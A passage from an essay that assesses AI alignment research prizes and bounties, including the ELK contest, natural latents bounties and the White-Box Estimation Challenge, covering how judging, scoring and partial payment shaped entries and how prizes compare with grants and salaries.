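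Much of the money, at least in the AI Alignment Prize, went to people who already worked on alignment, and some of them said the prize had made them finish or publish something. The table supports this, though neither view predicts it. The seven offers also suggest that broad problems attract more people and precise ones attract more specialists. But the organisers also varied the money, publicity and time allowed, and seven offers are too few to separate these causes.

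### What contests in industry found

Economists and management researchers have studied outsiders more systematically in industrial contests. In the best-known study, *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010), Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani analysed 166 scientific problems that research-intensive companies had posted through InnoCentive, an online service that offers cash for solutions. More than 12,000 scientists took part. They chose which problems to attempt, and the companies judged the solutions without knowing who had sent them.

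Jeppesen and Lakhani asked solvers how far each problem was from their own field of expertise, and found that solvers were more likely to win when the distance was greater. Women, whom the study treated as further from the centre of the scientific establishment, also did significantly better than men. Jeppesen and Lakhani's explanation was that people at the margin of a field bring different perspectives and rules of thumb, and so find approaches that insiders have overlooked.

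An earlier paper from the same project, *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (2007), reported that solvers had cracked about a third of the problems. The companies' own laboratories had failed with them. This is an impressive rate, and at first sight the alignment bounties compare badly. ARC and the natural latents sponsors posed four exact questions in all, and paid nobody in full for any of them. But suppose each question had the same one-in-three chance of a solution, independently of the others. The chance that all four would go unsolved is

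(2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.20

so this result would not be surprising even if the alignment questions were no harder than the industrial ones. Readers also appear to have refuted the May conjecture on natural latents, which one could reasonably count as an answer.

A better reason to doubt that the finding carries over is the way entries are judged. A company that wants a cheaper way to make a chemical can state the purity and cost it needs, then test an outsider's sample without knowing why the method works. In the ELK contest, ARC could judge proposals only by argument, which gives insiders an advantage they don't have when entries are judged by laboratory tests.

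Industrial solvers may also need only to recognise the problem, since many winners in the 2007 study had adapted something they had already worked out for another purpose. This is possible when a neighbouring field already has the answer, and Hazan's reference to ARC is a small example. It is less clear that any other field has a way to find out what a neural network knows.

The number of people reached also matters, because a sponsor who reaches only ten has much less chance of finding the one whose unusual background happens to fit. There were more than 12,000 scientists for the 166 problems, an average of over 70 per problem, though the number varied a lot. A reader of the May bounty thought that fewer than ten people had worked on its question.

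The outsiders in the 2010 study were scientists with expertise in a different subject, like Hazan and Ben-David. A student who has read about alignment for a month is also an outsider but has no established field to borrow from, so the study gives no reason to expect much from that student. The study also covers only people who chose to take part, and a chemist who attempts a biology problem has probably already noticed a connection. Its results therefore don't show that a sponsor would do well to give its problem to a random chemist.

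### Entrants who use AI systems

The definition of an outsider used here applies to people, so someone with no ties to the field who enters with the help of a language model still counts as an outsider. It is harder to say whether the idea came from outside. Jeppesen and Lakhani's explanation depends on solvers knowing different things, but everyone who uses the same model draws on much the same knowledge, and the sponsor can use it too.

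Attempts on the April conjecture give some evidence of how much the person using a language model still contributes. Lorell got a complete proof out of language models, while someone who prompted Anthropic's model Fable for about three weeks did not. Other people then used models to improve on Lorell's constant. The outcome evidently depended on more than the choice of model, though luck may explain part of the difference. Patience, a good formal statement of the problem and an earlier proof to start from all seem to have helped.

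In such cases the sponsor is paying partly for other people's time and computing. That can be worthwhile, because each person steers a model differently and tries things the sponsor would not have got round to. But it is a weaker reason for a prize than the hope of reaching someone with rare knowledge, and it will become weaker if models need less steering.

For now, language models seem to need some ideas from the people using them. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* (2026) listed development with language models among the approaches entrants could take. One contestant who used both Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could not remember Sol finding any significant improvement by itself. The same contestant tried to learn the subject from lessons created by the models, but decided that this would not work. If many entrants have the same experience, contests of this kind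 will train fewer recruits than the ELK contest did, since a person can now submit a program without learning why it works.

Entrants for the algorithmic prize must disclose their use of language models, so the Alignment Research Center can at least record which ideas entrants credit to a model and which to themselves.

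## How the rules and the judging affected the results

The organisers of the seven offers decided whom to pay by using their own judgement, checking a proof or measuring a score. The method they chose affected what people sent in and how much work the organisers had to do.

### Judgement, proof and score

Organisers who rely on their own judgement can pay for work that nobody could have specified beforehand, as Mowshowitz and Slepnev did when they gave first prize to Garrabrant's taxonomy. They can also change their rules. The Alignment Research Center had offered no prize below $5,000, but it added 24 awards of $1,000 for interesting proposals that did not meet its condition for a prize.

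Judgement also takes the most time per entry and leaves the most room for error. ARC confused two proposals by the same entrant, and noticed only because the entrant kept arguing. Seven people judged the 118 entries to AI Alignment Awards. The one winner whose idea a judge called new received the smallest prize. An entrant can exploit this kind of judging by writing what the judges already think. ARC told entrants which approaches it preferred and then paid for about fifteen versions of one idea, though nobody has shown that any entrant exploited the judging deliberately.

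A sponsor who asks for a proof can accept it without liking the result or knowing who sent it. ARC could pay Hazan and Ben-David for partial results on the matrix questions regardless of their views on alignment. But a sponsor who promises money for one theorem can easily overlook other useful work. The natural latents sponsors, for example, had promised nothing for finding an error in their own proof.

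Sponsors receive few proofs, but each can take days to check, as the flawed one about natural latents did. Checking proofs in Lean removes most of this work, though an entrant can still meet the stated terms without giving the sponsor what they wanted. If a stranger had sent in Lorell's theorem, the sponsors would have had to decide whether a constant of 1,771 earned the $500.

When a contest uses a numerical score, a computer grades every entry, so the organisers can accept far more of them. If two teams finish too close to call, AIcrowd will test them on more networks, but a judge who can't choose between two essays has no similar test to run. The organisers of the White-Box Estimation Challenge spent their time on measurement instead of judging. They built a tool to count arithmetic operations, corrected how much each operation counts, and now review suspicious code. Review continues after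 grading, so AIcrowd warns that an entry can appear on the leaderboard before anyone has cleared it.

Contestants adapted their entries to the details of the scoring. One of them, pranay212, used only 56,000 of a set of 65,536 pairs of directions, although the full set gave more accurate results in local tests. The full set left too little margin on difficult networks, and one failed network would have lowered the score more than the extra accuracy raised it.

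The public score may also have been misleading. According to jamesrahenry, the contestant keenanpepper compared the 50 networks behind the public leaderboard with random selections from the full public set. Only about one selection in 500 had an average as low. The hardest networks, which the leaderboard left out, accounted for about 36% of the error across the full set. Contestants who tuned their programs to the public networks may drop in the final ranking, which uses new ones.

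### Paying for partial progress

ARC did not expect a full solution in the ELK contest, so it had to pay for partial progress or pay nobody. It could choose whether to pay for partial progress on the matrix questions, and the work that won its three $500 awards helped it understand why the questions were hard. ALTER's judges would pay $50,000 for a substantial result in Kosoy's agenda and nothing for a smaller one. They received one entry and paid nothing.

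Partial payment lowers the entrant's risk, but it requires the sponsor to judge how much a result is worth, which the offer was supposed to avoid. A specialist can confirm that Ben-David's reduction is correct, but only ARC can decide whether it is worth $500. This matters little when the sums are small.

The terms of the April bounty on natural latents promised nothing for partial results, but some readers posted them anyway.

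### Publishing counterexamples

ARC published its counterexamples before the ELK contest opened, so entrants could avoid repeating strategies that had already failed and could check ARC's reasoning. In the comments on the rules, someone who had just won an award from ARC quoted one of ARC's counterexamples, to an idea about predicting hypothetical sensors, and tried to rebut it.

The rules allowed ARC to add counterexamples while the contest was running. But when ARC announced the first winners, it said it would release summaries of the proposals, with their counterexamples, after the deadline in mid-February. Later entrants therefore had little chance to learn the counterexamples to the first 30 proposals, which may be one reason so many of them sent in similar ideas. The delay also makes it less likely that late entrants did worse because they faced a longer list of counterexamples.

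ARC could have shared the counterexamples earlier, without defeating anyone's half-finished proposal, by splitting the contest into two rounds and publishing between them.

In the White-Box Estimation Challenge, pranay212 combined another team's method for skipping neurons that are nearly always inactive with a carefully chosen set of directions, an approach several contestants had described. In his later update, jamesrahenry called pranay212's entry the first published one assembled largely from other teams' published parts. Its error before the adjustment for computation was the lowest any published method had reached.

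### Changing the standard midway

ARC admitted that it had judged the two halves of the ELK contest slightly differently and had no time to go back and correct this. AIcrowd could correct such differences more easily because its entries are programs. When it opened Phase 1, it promised to re-evaluate every submission if it made major changes to how it counted computation.

Changes to the counting rules still hurt some contestants. An entry by konstantin_baltsat was in 16th place before one of these changes. The contestant later improved the program by about 3%, measured under the new rules, but finished 40th. Rivals were also submitting programs adapted to the new rules, so the change may not explain the whole fall.

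During the warm-up, an organiser told contestants to expect big changes in that round, smaller ones in Phase 1 and none in Phase 2, so that they would know how the organisers would grade them. The plan to correct pricing errors before the final ranking comes close to breaking this promise, although the rules allow operational fixes that apply to everyone.

Relaxing a standard does less harm than tightening it. When ARC widened its matrix offer to include a weaker result, nobody already working on the original question lost anything. But ARC's advice not to start work may have kept it from receiving a submission like Angell's.

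### A score prize beside a discretionary one

ARC set aside a fifth of the main prize money in each phase of the White-Box Estimation Challenge for the best algorithmic idea. jamesrahenry wrote that "score prizes reward silence, contribution prizes reward publishing". The contestant amalgonim looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than amalgonim's own, nearly all of them without a public explanation. Some contestants who did publish withheld part of their method. AIcrowd requires only prizewinners to release their code.

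The score will probably still affect who wins the discretionary prize, because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is likely to start with the highest-scoring entries. That could disadvantage contestants such as trim_qewas, who finished in the middle of the table but ruled out 54 families of methods by testing them with true values in place of estimates. This work may do more than a slightly better sampler would to help ARC understand the problem, which ARC says it wants.

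ARC Prize's unrelated contest on the ARC-AGI puzzles separates the two prizes more clearly. ARC Prize (2025) reported 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams and 90 papers, up from 47 papers the year before. So many of the papers were good that it added prizes for five more runners-up. ARC Prize's *Paper Prize* (2026) offers $450,000 for papers, which must come with working code but do not need a high score, so someone who has worked out why an approach fails has a realistic chance of winning.

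### Easier to judge, further from the question

Across the offers, the sponsors would have learned less about what they ultimately wanted to know from answers that were easier for a stranger to confirm.

| Offer | Who can confirm an answer | What an answer would leave undone |
|---|---|---|
| ELK contest | ARC | Little, if the method worked in practice |
| AI Alignment Awards | A panel of alignment researchers | Little, for a full solution to either problem |
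| Matrix completion | Specialists in algorithms | Estimating what a realistic network does |
| Natural latents | Any mathematician, or Lean | Applying the theory to real AI systems |
| White-Box Estimation Challenge | A computer | Estimating rare behaviour in trained networks |

A precise question can become harder to judge as it gets closer to the problem the organisers want solved. One contestant asked ARC for a second leaderboard using trained networks, the kind ARC ultimately cares about. An organiser replied that contestants could then use a great deal of computing in advance to fit a program that guesses a network's output from its weights. Such a program would be much harder for mechanistic methods to beat, although it might teach ARC very little. A leaderboard of random networks gives contestants less opportunity to do this.

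The pattern has exceptions. The AI Alignment Prize was hard to judge and had no central question, so a vague problem is not necessarily an important one. Snyder sent a contest with loose criteria an exact proof about the shutdown problem itself. Anyone can check the proof, because Snyder found a precise question within an imprecise one. Wentworth and Lorell planned to base nearly all their later work on the April conjecture, which a computer has now checked. The question was both central and exact within their theory, though the theory is still a long way from a method for training AI systems.

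The trade-off also changes as researchers learn to state their problems better. In 2021 ARC could describe what it wanted only through a story about a vault. By 2026, after more than four years of research, it had a problem that it considered central to its agenda and whose answers a computer could grade.

### A prize of up to a billion dollars

In autumn 2022 Rethink Priorities considered a much larger and heavily advertised alignment prize. It was about 70% confident that the total cost would be between $10 million and $2 billion. The low end assumes a $1 million pilot that fails, with running costs of ten times the prize. The high end allows for offering $1 billion more than once.

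To estimate how much research this would buy, the study started from a guess that people had spent a million hours on one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and multiplied by seven. It then guessed that an alignment prize would attract a fortieth as much work:

7,000,000 ÷ 40 = 175,000 hours

By the study's count, this is a little over 5% of all the time people had spent on AI safety. The study estimated a 5% chance that a prize would attract 1.75 million hours of work, a quarter as much as the Millennium problems. For 175,000 hours of work, a $1 billion prize would pay about $5,700 an hour and a $100 million prize about $570, assuming somebody wins.

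The author called the work very preliminary and likely to contain mistakes, and later thought it would have been better to start from existing alignment prizes. The ELK contest can be used for a rough estimate of that kind. Its first 30 proposals came from 25 people, so all 197 may have come from about 164. Karnofsky estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on his own entry. If he was typical, entrants spent between 3,300 and 4,900 hours in total, and ARC paid about $55 to $85 per hour. At that rate, 175,000 hours would cost $10 million to $15 million. Karnofsky may not have been typical, and the rate would probably rise once a prize had reached everyone who was easily interested. Still, the comparison suggests that spending a billion dollars would be a very expensive way to attract attention.

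The study credits Mark Xu of ARC with the point that outside researchers are unlikely to commit their time to a contest if the standard is "These five alignment researchers liked it". ARC had just run a contest judged in much this way, and has not published how many entrants were outsiders. The precisely stated matrix questions reached at least two outsiders, which fits Xu's view but is only weak evidence for it.

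Money did not seem to be the main obstacle in 2022. The Future Fund, a foundation backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said it wanted to run "bold and decisive tests of prize-based philanthropy", and its suggestions included reverse-engineering an entire neural network the size of GoogLeNet, a 2014 image-recognition system. In *What’s an AI alignment result or product that would make sense*, a forum discussion of what a $1 billion prize might reward, one contributor expected funders to be enthusiastic but thought defining the goal and judging entries would be a lot of work.

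Rethink Priorities concluded that the main thing missing was a suitable question. It wanted one that nearly all alignment researchers accepted, that the intended entrants liked, and that a firm sceptic had tried to find flaws in.

The offers since then largely support this conclusion. Sponsors have found exact questions, but nobody has proposed paying millions for an answer to any of them. The White-Box Estimation Challenge has come closest, with well over a thousand graded submissions for a little over $150,000. Even a perfect answer would cover only the base case of ARC's plan. ALTER's $50,000 prize shows that offering money achieves little if few people understand the question.

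The study may have overvalued hours of outside work. Since 2022, language models have made some of this work much cheaper, at least for exact questions like the April conjecture. A sponsor with such a question can now try the models on it before advertising a prize.

### Prizes, grants and salaries

Delaney argued that prizes suit a sponsor who cannot predict who will solve its problem, and *A Guide to Challenge Prizes 2026* (2026) gives similar advice. In the best example, ARC paid Hazan $500 for a result and a useful reference without having to pick him in advance.

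Grants are better for people who cannot afford to work for months without knowing whether anyone will pay them. While the ELK contest was open, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered grants of up to $1 million for up to two years. Anyone could apply, including independent researchers, if their project fitted certain research directions. A $1 million grant would be more than twice what all seven offers have paid so far. A grant can also cover work whose goal changes along the way, as ARC's requirements for a heuristic estimator did in 2023. A contest entrant who discovers that the question is wrong may get nothing for it.

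The case for salaries is that alignment problems take sustained attention. Rethink Priorities thought that very large salaries might be better than a prize because they buy nearly full-time work instead of perhaps ten hours of optional attention. Salaries also save the time it takes to run a contest. On the rough figures above, ARC's prize money came to about the hourly pay of someone earning $110,000 to $170,000 a year, not counting the time ARC spent reading proposals.

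If ARC had hired people instead, it would have had to choose whom to employ. By spending $274,000 on prizes, it saw how perhaps 160 people approached its main problem. One of the winners, Jacob Hilton, is now an organiser of its 2026 contest.
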